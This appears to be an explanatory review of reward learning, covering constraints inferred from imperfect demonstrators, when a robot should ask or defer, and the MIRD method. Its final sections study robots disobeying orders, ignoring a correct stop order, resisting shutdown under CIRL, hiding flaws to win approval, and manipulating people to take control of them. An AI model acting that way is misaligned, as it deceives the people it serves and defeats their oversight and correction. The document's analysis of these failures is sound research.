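In one of the choices used in Bonn, a random draw determined what two lotteries would pay:

| Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery is better by the dominance rule. Both have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. Choosing the second lottery loses 36 cents on average, but it avoids the outcome in the last row, where someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. Choosing the second is a mistake if only the money counts, but it may be reasonable if she also wants to avoid regret, which the stated payoffs leave out.

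When the display showed how the two lotteries' payoffs lined up, 52% of people broke the dominance rule at least once in two such questions. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries with each one's prizes simply listed in order of size, and nobody broke it. The difference in behaviour doesn't show whether the second display helped people see which lottery was better or hid a comparison that mattered to them. A robot that shows the porter a map with only journey times has a similar problem, because the map may correct her mistake or just draw her attention away from whatever else she cares about.

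Explaining a rule can also change people's answers. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices that tested the sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. They then presented arguments for and against what people had chosen. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, few people changed their choices. But in a later, larger version with real payments, according to Herweg and colleagues, people's choices violated the principle systematically only after they had read the arguments. The arguments may have helped people express a preference they already had, or given them a new one.

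Even when an expert corrects his own choice, the original choice may have been a mistake or may have reflected a constraint he never stated. Leonard Savage included the sure-thing principle in his theory of rational choice, but violated the theory when he first encountered the Allais paradox. After reasoning about it, he changed his answer and concluded that he had corrected an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine that reasoning in light of behavioural economists' claims that they can identify the "latent" preferences of people who choose irrationally. Savage's change of mind shows what he accepted after thinking about it, but not that he had wanted the same thing all along.

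The robot would do better to ask the porter for her reason first, correct any false fact she mentions, and then see which way she goes. If it starts by explaining that crossing saves time and then asks whether she made a mistake, it has argued for crossing before hearing why she didn't cross.

### Choosing the most informative question

The robot can also question the manager who designed its reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends inverse reward design with a method for choosing what to ask her, which addresses a gap in the original method. A single reward that works well in training shows which behaviour she thinks is best there, but little about how she would rank the others.

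In the paper's example, Alice sets up an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. During training, she adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picks one, and it later buys her an overnight flight to save money.

The active method would have asked her to choose between two rewards that ignore stops, one leading the assistant to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she prefers the second because she would pay up to $3 to avoid the night. Her answer reveals a preference that her original reward left out. Small comparisons like this can, in principle, reveal a complete ranking. If a perfectly reliable designer is asked for the best of ten rewards, she can give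 only ten possible answers, but comparing the rewards in pairs can distinguish 3.6 million rankings.

The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

Expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the learner knew the true reward, which comes from noise in the designer's answers.

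In the delivery example, the robot could show the manager a floor plan and ask him to choose between the time-only reward and the one that penalises entering the room. Suppose it starts from a 33% belief in a ban, the manager knows whether there is one, and his β is 0.1. The robot can choose among three floor plans:

| Floor plan | Belief in a ban if he picks time-only | Belief if he picks the room penalty | Expected gain |
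|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor only | 33% | 33% | 0 bits |
| The real building | 0.6% | 52% | 0.27 bits |
| A longer corridor, with a return of −30 | 3.5% | 87% | 0.57 bits |

On the first plan, the manager's answer is completely unpredictable but contains no information, because both rewards produce the same route. On the plan of the real building, he is still nearly indifferent if the room is open. The most useful question is about the imaginary building with the longer corridor, because the wrong reward loses 26 points there whether the room is open or off limits, which makes his answer more reliable in both cases.

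The 2018 experiments used simulated designers. In one task, an assistant chose from 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In another, a robot moved around a grid of hot and cold objects. After about five questions, even randomly chosen small comparisons led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively choosing the questions improved it further. Building each question one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions. Another version, which asked the designer to adjust the weights of a few features, could identify rewards in which features interacted, although every question used a simple weighted sum.

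These results show that the method can work when people answer as the learner expects. The simulated designers made errors at the rate the learner assumed, and the researchers left tests with real users for later. They also acknowledge that the method can't infer the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, so it would not have asked Alice the engineer about lava. Similarly, a robot with no concept of a restricted room can't choose to ask about one.

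### Training people to give the expected answers

A learner could train people to answer as its model predicts, instead of improving its model of how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this idea in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (latest revision April 2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often infers a reward from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, which requires an assumption about how people make those comparisons.

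In one common model, people judge each clip by its total reward. In another, they judge it by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. In the researchers' delivery game, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. In one five-move clip, the vehicle might turn away from the goal to collect a coin, for a total of −4. In another, it might head straight for the goal without reaching it, for a total of −5. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second has the lower regret if the coin wasn't worth the trip.

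After participants learned the game's reward, the researchers tried to influence how they compared clips. Showing them each clip's total reward or regret moved their answers towards the matching model, and so did teaching them to calculate it. Changing only the wording had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" significantly increased agreement with the total-reward model, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly increase agreement with the regret model. The training and wording tests had only nine or ten people in each group.

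In most cases, the learner also recovered a better reward from the influenced answers. But training people to use total reward made the learned reward worse, even though their answers fit that model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the total-reward model, which can leave the underlying reward hard to identify. Training people to use regret in one game had no significant effect on their answers in another, probably because the calculations had tired them. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question designed to favour a third model significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

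The researchers could detect these problems because they had given participants the reward and could compare it with what the learner inferred. A learner in real use can't make that comparison, so it may treat a better fit as evidence that it has understood people. When people's answers seem random, the learner may be missing something they care about, and the training could remove this warning by teaching people to give the expected answers.

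The training is meant to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That is easier in a game where the points cover everything that matters. Suppose the robot's designers teach the porter to compare routes by adding up the minutes. She may then correctly report that crossing the room is better by that measure, and never mention that she isn't allowed in.

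## Does the demonstrator's constraint bind the learner too?

Suppose the porter pushes a heavy trolley on her rounds, and the trolley can't get over the room's raised doorstep. She always takes the corridor because it is her only route. She hasn't made a mistake, and nobody has forbidden the room. A robot that can climb the step should go through the room, for a return of −4 instead of −6.

Her detours look the same as they would under a ban. If the trolley explanation starts at a probability of 10%, as the locked door did, the probability of a ban is again 33% after three detours. But correcting her beliefs won't help this time, because she already has the facts right.

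### Unable or not allowed

Scobee and Sastry count behaviour as constrained if it is possible in the model but "infeasible or prohibited" in reality. Their car example includes one limit of each kind, a weak engine and a legal speed limit. Their algorithm treats the two limits the same way, since the demonstrations never exceed either one. This works for predicting what the same car will do next, but a faster car on the same road still has to obey the speed limit and can ignore the engine limit.

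Sorting limits into rules and inabilities doesn't fully settle which ones apply to the learner. The learner also needs to know whether the reason for each limit applies to it. Fumes might keep people out of a room without harming a robot, while a floor too weak for a loaded trolley may also be too weak for the robot. In the bridge example from Anwar and colleagues, the reason does apply to the learner, because a lion attacks anyone who tries to cross.

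### A capable person with an awkward tool

The joystick operators in Li and colleagues' work know the task and are limited only by the interface. The learner infers a reward function from the states the demonstrator passed through, ignoring her actions. A neural network learns to score each state by how close it is to the goal, so that a state n steps before the end of a demonstration scores δⁿ. With δ = 0.95, a state 10 steps from the goal scores 0.60 and a state 30 steps away scores 0.21. The robot's reward for each move is the change in score.

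States the demonstrator never visited are hard to score. An earlier method pushed their scores towards zero, so a robot that tried a shortcut seemed to be losing progress. Li and colleagues instead look for stretches of the robot's own attempts that begin and end in states the network can score reliably. To judge reliability, they run the network several times with random parts switched off and check how much the scores vary. They then fill in the scores between the two ends, so that a shortcut looks like steady progress. For example, if a stretch begins 30 steps from the goal and ends 10 steps from it, the state halfway along counts as 20 steps away and scores 0.36.

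Methods for imperfect demonstrators usually assume that the demonstrator and the learner can take the same actions, and that the best behaviour is somewhere in the data among worse attempts. The learner then ranks the attempts or filters out the noise. This doesn't help when the demonstrator uses a joystick that moves the robot along one axis at a time, because no demonstration contains the diagonal movement the robot needs.

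| Task | Limit on the demonstrator | Demonstrator | Best comparison method | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | No diagonal moves | 32 steps | More than 32 steps | 25.2 steps (the minimum is 24) |
| Maze | A tenth of full acceleration | 264 steps | 113 steps | 100 to 103 steps |
| Real WidowX arm | One axis at a time | Not reported | 100 seconds | 12 seconds |

The method also beat the alternatives in two simulated tasks where an arm picked up or pushed an object. In the maze, it reached the goal every time, and all its actions were outside the demonstrator's range. When a method imitated the demonstrator's sequence of states, all its actions were also outside that range, but it succeeded in only 51% of attempts. Penalising the earlier goal-progress method for taking longer didn't close the gap. The new method is sensitive to some settings, though. When the researchers pre-trained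 the network for ten rounds instead of two, the average grid route grew to 33.5 steps, which is worse than the demonstration.

### When the slow route was slow for safety

Li and colleagues list safety as one reason a demonstrator's actions may be limited, yet their method lifts every limit on them. Lifting a limit makes sense if it exists because people are clumsy with joysticks, but not if it protects something the robot could also damage.

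Suppose an operator moves the robot's arm from a shelf to a table in a wide arc because a colleague often works in the space between. The robot then tries the direct line. Its attempt starts and ends in states that the demonstrations covered, so the method can fill in rising scores for the states between them, including those where the arm passes through the space where the colleague puts her hands. The robot then learns to go through that space, and nothing in its reward discourages this unless a collision stops it from reaching the table.

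The delivery robot would make the same error. The shortcut leaves the porter's route at one door and rejoins it at the other, so crossing the room would look like progress whether or not the room was off limits. If the room was off limits, every delivery through it would be 50 points worse than one by the detour, and the robot's score wouldn't show the loss. The method is more likely to detect damage that is visible at the end, such as a spilled drink, because the final state would then differ from the demonstrated ones.

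The experiments don't test this. The researchers chose the limits and knew the robot was free to exceed them. In some comparison runs the robot had the same limits as the demonstrator, but the simulator enforced them, so the robot never had to work out that they applied.

Other experiments show that some slowness has a purpose. Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *VOLT*, trained robots on sped-up demonstrations. Speeding up every part of a task made the robot spill water from a cup it was carrying. In another task, the robot had to move a tower of loose blocks, and the tower fell apart with two existing methods. One marked the whole transfer as safe to speed up because the arm moved in a straight line. The other, *DemoSpeedup* (2025), looks for parts of a task where operators act consistently, on the theory that they do so where precision matters. It kept switching between fast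 and slow during the transfer.

Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues gave the whole video to a vision-language model, which recognised that the tower might fall and marked the transfer as needing care. On a plug-insertion task, their approach cut the average time from 46 seconds to 19 and raised the success rate from 53% to 63%. When they removed the worked examples and general guidance from the model's instructions, the success rate dropped to 32%. Video can show why someone is moving slowly when the reason is visible, as with a stack of loose blocks, but it may not show that a room is off limits.

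### Does the limit disappear with a better tool?

The robot could watch what the porter does with a trolley that can climb steps. If she still goes around, the probability of a ban rises to about 80%, and if she crosses, it falls almost to zero. The calculation is the same as when she learned that the door was unlocked.

This test can mislead when the rule concerns the tool. Suppose nothing on wheels may enter the room. If the porter leaves her trolley behind and carries the parcel in by hand, the robot may conclude that she left the trolley only because of the doorstep, and roll in on its own wheels.

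Researchers have indirectly tested how a better tool affects speed. *RePace* (2026) notes that even experienced operators may move a robot cautiously by remote control, and that a robot trained on their demonstrations can be slow even in open space. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two large collections of demonstrations, one in which people controlled a robot arm remotely and one in which they moved a gripper by hand. They used the model to estimate how fast the handheld demonstrators would have followed the remote operators' paths. The typical speed-up was 1.28 times in transit and 1.57 times near grasps and releases.

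The estimate suggests that much of the slowing near objects came from the interface, which is surprising because it looks like care that the task requires. If so, a method that preserves all slow movement near objects would also preserve some of the operator's difficulties with the interface. However, the two collections didn't record the same people doing the same tasks with both tools. The comparison also covers only pace, so it doesn't show whether people would drop a safety limit if they had a better tool.

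Moon and colleagues also dealt with limits that apply to the robot but not to the person. Matching a human pace can require more speed, acceleration or torque than the arm can deliver, so their controller slows the arm wherever it would exceed its limits. With this controller, even a robot trained at the original recorded pace folded a towel in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 of 30 with a standard controller. In a cup-stacking test, using the fastest quarter of the handheld demonstrations as the target pace cut the average time from 6.02 seconds to 3.50, with 29 successes in 30 attempts both before and after. Their method can't exceed a pace that somebody has demonstrated, which they count as a limitation. This limit also gives some protection when the learner may be missing a safety rule, since at least one person has moved that fast.

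A debate about infants shows how hard it is to change only the tool. In a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, an adult switched on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of infants copied her, but only 21% did when she was holding a blanket around herself with them, according to *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017). One explanation is that the infants understood that her hands were occupied and theirs were free.

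Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket was simply distracting. They found a similar difference, 71% against 29%, but when the adult had also worn the blanket during a five-minute warm-up, 73% of the infants copied her, even though her hands were still occupied. Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children. The adults in those studies gave no sign of being cold, however, which may have made the reason for the blanket less clear. A new trolley could confuse the robot in a similar way if the porter receives it along with new instructions about where to go.

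### Do demonstrators with other abilities keep to it?

The robot could also watch a colleague who carries parcels by hand. If she has the same reward and β as the porter and also goes around, the doorstep is a poor explanation and a ban becomes more likely.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) explains why differences in ability matter even when the hazard is real. A driver in a forest wants to avoid hitting trees, so she also avoids every combination of position and speed from which she could no longer avoid hitting one. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube. We can't tell from her safe drives whether she is avoiding only the trees or the whole tube, because the best driving is the same in both cases. A learner that forbids everything she avoids will forbid the whole tube.

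The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. If a fallen tree blocks a track too narrow to steer around it, a car has to stop before reaching the tree. At 20 metres per second, it needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², but only 25 metres at 8 m/s². If a learner with the better brakes adopts the other car's constraint, it will start braking 25 metres earlier than necessary.

Qadri and colleagues inferred constraints from about 200 demonstrations for each of two simulated cars, which had to avoid the same round obstacle. The less agile car produced the larger forbidden region. The researchers argue mathematically that a more agile learner would be too cautious if it adopted that region. A constraint learned from a very agile car covers little more than the obstacle, so a less agile learner can use it as long as it allows for its own stopping distance.

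They suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different abilities, inferring a constraint from each and keeping only the region that all of them forbid. They leave testing this to future work. A single demonstrator who breaks a real rule could remove it from the result. The method could also keep a rule that doesn't apply to the learner. If fumes keep every porter out of the room, comparing porters will never show that a robot could go in.

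### Do people object when someone crosses it?

People's objections can be evidence about whether a constraint applies to the learner. Suppose a robot announces that it is about to enter a room, and a bystander would object 80% of the time if the room is off limits to robots and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the prior probability of a ban is 33%, an objection raises it to 89% and silence lowers it to 9%. If there is only a 30% chance that anyone hears the announcement, silence lowers it only to 28%. A bystander who objects may also be wrong about the rule or just dislike having robots around.

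There seems to be no direct test of whether objections separate a demonstrator's limits from rules that bind the learner. The closest work, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), used feedback on one simulated robot to learn what counts as unsafe, leaving out information about the robot's own speed and acceleration. It then used the learned safety costs to train a robot with a different body, which did about as well as one trained with the true costs. Anwar and colleagues likewise report that constraints learned from demonstrations can transfer to robots with different bodies. These results show that a learner can carry a shared constraint from one body to another, but not that it can recognise which constraints are shared.

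## What should the learner do while it cannot tell?

After three detours by the porter, the delivery robot estimates a 33% probability that crossing the room is banned, and it still has a parcel to deliver. It can override the porter and cross the room, defer to her and go around, or ask the manager and wait for his reply.

### Override, ask or defer

Crossing gains 2 points over the detour if the room is open and loses 50 if it is off limits. If p is the probability of a ban, overriding the porter changes the expected return by

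2 × (1 − p) − 50 × p

This is above zero only when p is below 2 ÷ 52, or 3.8%. At 33%, crossing would lose about 15 points on average. The robot should not cross even at 5%, its belief before it has seen the porter do anything.

Suppose the delay from asking a question loses the robot 0.5 points and the manager's answer is always right. After asking, the robot will cross only if the room is open, so asking is worth 2 × (1 − p) − 0.5. That is better than going around if p is below 75% and better than crossing if p is above 1%. The robot should therefore ask when p is 33%. If the porter has heard that the door is unlocked and still goes around, p is 80% and the robot should go around without asking. If the robot thinks the manager tested his reward with the room on the plan, p is 0.5% after one detour and the robot should cross without asking.

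Software designers have used thresholds of this kind since the 1990s. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked her when it was moderate and opened her calendar when it was high. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but asking causes needless delay when she does want the action. The thresholds could also change with her situation. For example, an interruption would be more disruptive if she was absorbed in other work, so the program needed a higher probability before acting.

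For a gain g, a loss L and a question that costs c, the robot should cross when p is below c ÷ L, go around when p is above 1 − c ÷ g, and ask in between:

| Gain if open | Loss if off limits | Without a question, cross below | With a question, ask between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 3.8% | 1% and 75% |
| 2 | 5 | 29% | 10% and 75% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% and 75% |
| 20 | 50 | 29% | 1% and 97.5% |

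The robot asks at lower probabilities of a ban when the loss is larger, and at higher probabilities when the gain is larger. In the original example, asking is never worthwhile if the penalty for a question is more than 1.92 points.

The range is much wider if one answer covers many deliveries. For a hundred deliveries, the robot should ask whenever p is between 0.01% and 99.75%, assuming the rule doesn't change and nothing else would reveal it.

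A robot that decides whether to ask based only on its own confidence would miss this. At a 5% belief in a ban, it is 95% sure that the room is open, so under a rule of "ask if less than 90% sure" it would cross without asking, at an average loss of 0.6 points. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead have language models calculate the expected benefit of each question. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates the user's answers and calculates how much they would improve its final choice. It asks the best question only if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

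Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, but the calculation isn't specific to those models. It needs good probability estimates and users who know the answer.

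### Answers that may be wrong

The manager may not know the answer. He might have missed a notice, or he might say "yes, fine" without checking. If his errors are equally likely in both directions, the range in which the robot should ask shrinks quickly:

| How often the answer is right | Ask between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% and 75% |
| 99% | 1.1% and 60% |
| 90% | 1.5% and 19% |
| 80% | 2.2% and 9.5% |
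| 60% | Never |

After three detours, the robot shouldn't ask a manager who is right 90% of the time. If he says the room is open, the probability of a ban falls from 33% to about 5%, which is still too high for the robot to cross it. Neither answer would change what the robot does, so the question would be useless even if asking carried no penalty. For the question to be worth half a point, he would have to be right a little over 95% of the time.

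It's also better to ask an overcautious manager than a careless one. If the manager never misses a real ban but reports one 10% of the time when none exists, asking is worthwhile up to a probability of 72%. If he never invents a ban but misses a real one 10% of the time, the limit is 21%.

Doctors face the same choice between treating a patient, withholding treatment and ordering an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews estimates of how probable tuberculosis should be before a doctor starts treatment without further tests. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment typically give 2% to 3%. Most doctors say they would want a probability of at least 20% to 50%.

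The gap could come from a mistake by the doctors. But de Rooij and colleagues also suggest that doctors may feel worse about a death they cause by treating than about one they allow by not treating. In that case, the calculation leaves out something the doctors care about. Likewise, whoever supplied the robot's figure of 50 points may have forgotten part of the harm.

### Why multiplying the evidence can fail

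The robot may also have evidence from the manager's stated reward. If it knows how both people make decisions, it can multiply the likelihood ratios. But suppose it assumes that the manager tested his reward with the room on the plan, and that each of the porter's detours is a fresh decision with β = 1. The manager's omission of a ban then counts 82 to 1 against one, and each detour counts 8.4 to 1 in favour. If the robot starts with a 5% belief in a ban, that belief becomes 4% after two detours, 27% after three and 96% after five.

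The robot ends up confident, and the calculation gives no sign that an assumption may be wrong. For example, the manager may never have thought about the room, or the porter may believe the door is locked. The final belief depends mainly on which of two doubtful models assigns more weight to its evidence.

Multiplying the probabilities can even make the robot favour an answer that neither source supports. In the example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. Suppose pasta is also available, and that what she says has a probability of 90% if she prefers toast, 2% if she prefers pasta and 0.01% if she prefers cake. What she eats has a probability of 0.01% if she prefers toast, 2% if she prefers pasta and 90% if she prefers cake. Multiplying gives 0.00009 for toast, 0.00009 for cake and 0.0004 for pasta. If all three preferences were equally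 likely beforehand, the robot is now 69% sure that she wants pasta.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the learner should become less certain when two sources conflict badly, because at least one of the models must be confidently wrong and the learner doesn't know which. They therefore look for a broader set of candidate rewards that takes both sources into account.

### Four requirements for a combined belief

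They list four properties that the set of candidates should ideally have:

- **Every mixture of weights.** Each source may be wrong about different features, so the set should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. The set should include rewards that favour the two middle flights, since she may want a compromise.
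- **Agreement where the sources agree.** If both rewards lead a robot to use soap when it washes dishes, the candidates should do so too, and the robot needn't ask about soap.
- **Balance.** The candidates should lead to the behaviour that each source favours about equally often. Otherwise a source that happens to use bigger numbers would dominate.

The first and third properties conflict. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the robot can save time by trusting them, but it will then be unprepared if both are wrong.

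### How MIRD samples rewards

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of combining their numbers. To draw one candidate reward, it takes these steps:

1. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of demonstrations. Each one follows the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

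Repeating this gives some candidates that lead to the first source's behaviour, some that lead to the second's and some that lead to a mixture. If both sources make the robot use soap equally often, every candidate does too.

By Theorem 2, a robot that follows any of these candidates earns, on average, at least as much true return as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. The proof relies on the true reward being a weighted sum of features. Each candidate produces average feature totals on the straight line between those of the two original rewards, so the true return changes linearly along that line and is lowest at one end.

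Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound of its kind, but it offers little protection if one source is dangerously wrong. For the delivery robot, the two sources could be the manager's reward, which favours crossing, and a reward learned from the porter, which favours the detour. If the room is off limits, the theorem guarantees only that the robot will score at least −56, its score for crossing every time.

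A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", handles the first requirement. In the second step, it draws from every mixture of the two sources' weights. If one source gives cake 3 points and toast 0, and the other does the reverse, MIRD-IF also considers rewards that give 3 points to both or 0 to both. It allows for more ways the sources can be wrong but gives up the stricter forms of agreement.

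### The cooking experiments

The researchers tested these methods in a simulated kitchen. The robot could turn flour into pasta, or into dough that it could then make into cake or toast. It could not undo any of these steps. The robot planned with a penalty for losing the ability to satisfy any of the candidate rewards.

In the first test, both sources gave pasta 1 point. One gave cake 3 points and toast 0, and the other gave toast 3 and cake 0. The MIRD robot made dough, because cake and toast both need it and pasta was not the best dish under either source. The MIRD-IF robot left the flour alone, because one of its mixtures combined the zero for cake with the zero for toast, which made pasta the best dish.

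Whether making dough was right depends on how far the robot should trust the sources when they agree. The researchers counted the result as a success under their standard for agreement and a failure under their standard for mixtures. No experiment in this kitchen could settle which standard matters more.

In the second test, the written reward and the reward the robot inferred from a cake already in the kitchen both favoured cake. Both versions of MIRD made another cake. A simpler method that put a bell curve around the average of the two rewards did nothing, because it assigned a probability of about 22% to Alice disliking cakes.

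In the third test, one source gave toast 1 point and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the rewards always produced toast. MIRD was the least likely to favour toast just because its reward was larger. MIRD-IF was slightly worse because two of its four mixtures favoured toast and only one favoured cake. Both methods usually made dough when they succeeded, but they sometimes did nothing because the inference step had wrongly given dough a negative reward.

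These 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest. The kitchen was tiny, the robot had an exact model of it, and each qualitative result came from only five random seeds. MIRD also has to solve a full inverse reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, which would be very slow in a realistic setting.

*MAVRL* (2026) addresses scale by training a model to approximate the learner's updated belief from several kinds of feedback at once. In its experiments, combining them improved both the inferred rewards and the resulting behaviour. But each kind of feedback still enters through its own likelihood, so a seriously wrong model of one kind could still mislead the learner, which is the problem MIRD was designed for.

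### Pausing before an irreversible step

The kitchen robot's planning rule can also be used without MIRD. For each action, it calculates an impact, which is how much the action would reduce the robot's ability to satisfy each candidate reward later:

impact = the average, over candidate rewards, of max(value after doing nothing − value after the action, 0)

The robot then picks the action with the highest expected return minus λ times the impact, where λ sets how cautious the robot is. An earlier method subtracted a similar penalty from the reward, which discouraged the robot from starting a plan that would have a large impact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the robot chooses its next action, so it can begin such a plan and stop just before the step that would close off an option.

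The porter's route passes the door of the room, so the delivery robot can carry the parcel that far before it has to choose between crossing the room and going around. Suppose λ is 1 and the robot assigns a 33% probability to a ban. Crossing has an expected return of −21.3 and an impact of 16.7, for a score of −38. Going around scores −7.3, because it gives up the chance to save 2 points if the room is open. Waiting has no impact and scores −6, minus a penalty for the delay. The robot therefore waits at the door as long as that penalty is less than 1.3 points.

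But the comparison stays the same however long the robot waits, so if nobody answers its question, it may stand at the door all day. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) calls situations like this "safety traps", in which an assistant keeps avoiding harm but never achieves what the person wanted. A time limit would solve the problem here, since the robot can always take the corridor. A fallback is harder to find for the kitchen robot, because every dish uses up the flour.

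Waiting is most useful early. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when a software agent can hand a decision to an expert, the expert can help most before the agent commits to anything, and may be able to recover less as side effects build up. If the robot asks about the room when already halfway across, the answer can no longer prevent the breach.

The rule also protects only the options that matter under some candidate reward. The MIRD robot would use up the flour because none of its candidates favoured pasta. A robot with no candidate that included a ban would have no reason to pause at the door. Unlike the worst-case planning in Lavaland, this rule averages over the candidates, so a severe harm may not affect the robot's choice if its estimated probability is very low.

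### When does disobedience help?

Deferring to the porter is a little like obeying an order, and a robot could obey every time. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what it would lose by doing so in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person knows the true reward and orders the robot to take an action at each step, but sometimes chooses badly. The robot infers what she wants from all her orders so far, then decides whether to obey the latest one.

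A robot with a correct model provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys, because it can always choose to obey and departs from an order only when it expects a better result. It should always obey only if the person never makes mistakes.

The robot's advantage comes from combining many orders. Suppose a manager picks the better of two routes 80% of the time, and his mistakes are independent. The majority of nine orders about the same choice will be right 98% of the time, so a robot that follows the majority corrects most of his mistakes. The more often people make mistakes, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

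But this assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. Suppose it can represent only how long each route takes, and the manager orders it to take the corridor, which is slower than crossing the room but faster than using an outside staircase. If the robot infers that he prefers faster routes, it will cross the room, and if it infers that he prefers slower ones, it will take the stairs. No preference about time alone makes the corridor the best route, so the robot will never choose it, however often he gives the order.

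In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot that lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot obey more often, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally, then counts how many it would have followed if each were the only order it had seen. A robot that picks the reward under which an order is most probable should almost always follow that order, unless its features can't explain it. If the robot would often have disobeyed, it probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In simulations, this test improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen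 them in the long run when none were.

But the learner can't tell from repeated orders, any more than from repeated detours, that a person wrongly believes something is banned. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

### How a wrong model of people defeats deference

Suppose the manager sees the robot heading for the room and tells it to stop. He always gives this order if the room is off limits, and gives it by mistake 10% of the time if the room is open. The order therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by ten. A robot that initially put the chance of a ban at 5% now puts it at 34%, so it stops. If it had started at 0.06%, because it assumed that he had tested his reward with the room on the plan, its estimate would rise only to 0.6%, so it would treat the order as a mistake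 and cross the room.

If he had never thought about the room, the robot has ignored a correct order because of one wrong assumption about how he wrote the reward. Asking him more questions wouldn't help, because the robot would discount his answers in the same way.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, examines a weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. If she never makes mistakes and asking her doesn't reduce the reward, the machine always has reason to let her switch it off, because she would do so only when that was better. This reason is weaker if she can make mistakes or if asking her reduces the reward. In the post's examples, the machine tends to pause or act cautiously rather than continue with a rejected plan. According to one reply, human error matters less than a wrong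 model of it, since a machine that knew exactly how people err could allow for it.

Thought experiments from online discussions of CIRL show how a machine can go wrong by assuming that people act rationally on full information:

- A person gives up on a puzzle that she could solve with a hint. The machine assumes she could have solved it anyway, concludes that she doesn't want to and never offers the hint.
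- A builder robot hides the flaws in a house, and the buyer approves it. The robot assumes she would have spotted the flaws and rejected the house if she minded being deceived, so it concludes that she doesn't mind.
- A person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when she sees them in pairs, but picks C most often when she sees all three. To save effort, the machine shows her only B and C. She picks B, and it becomes confident that B is her favourite.

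In each case, the machine helps produce the misleading evidence. It withholds the hint, hides the flaws or limits the choice, then treats the person's response as a free and informed decision.

### The case for taking control, and the reply

Milli and colleagues let the robot choose only its own actions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if a robot can also change how people behave, for example through manipulative advertising or, in extreme cases, drugs or brain surgery. Suppose the robot knows what someone wants, but she plans imperfectly and gets less reward than she could. If the robot made her plan perfectly for the same reward, she would get the maximum, so a robot that cares only about that reward has a reason to take control of her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of the argument for disobedience.

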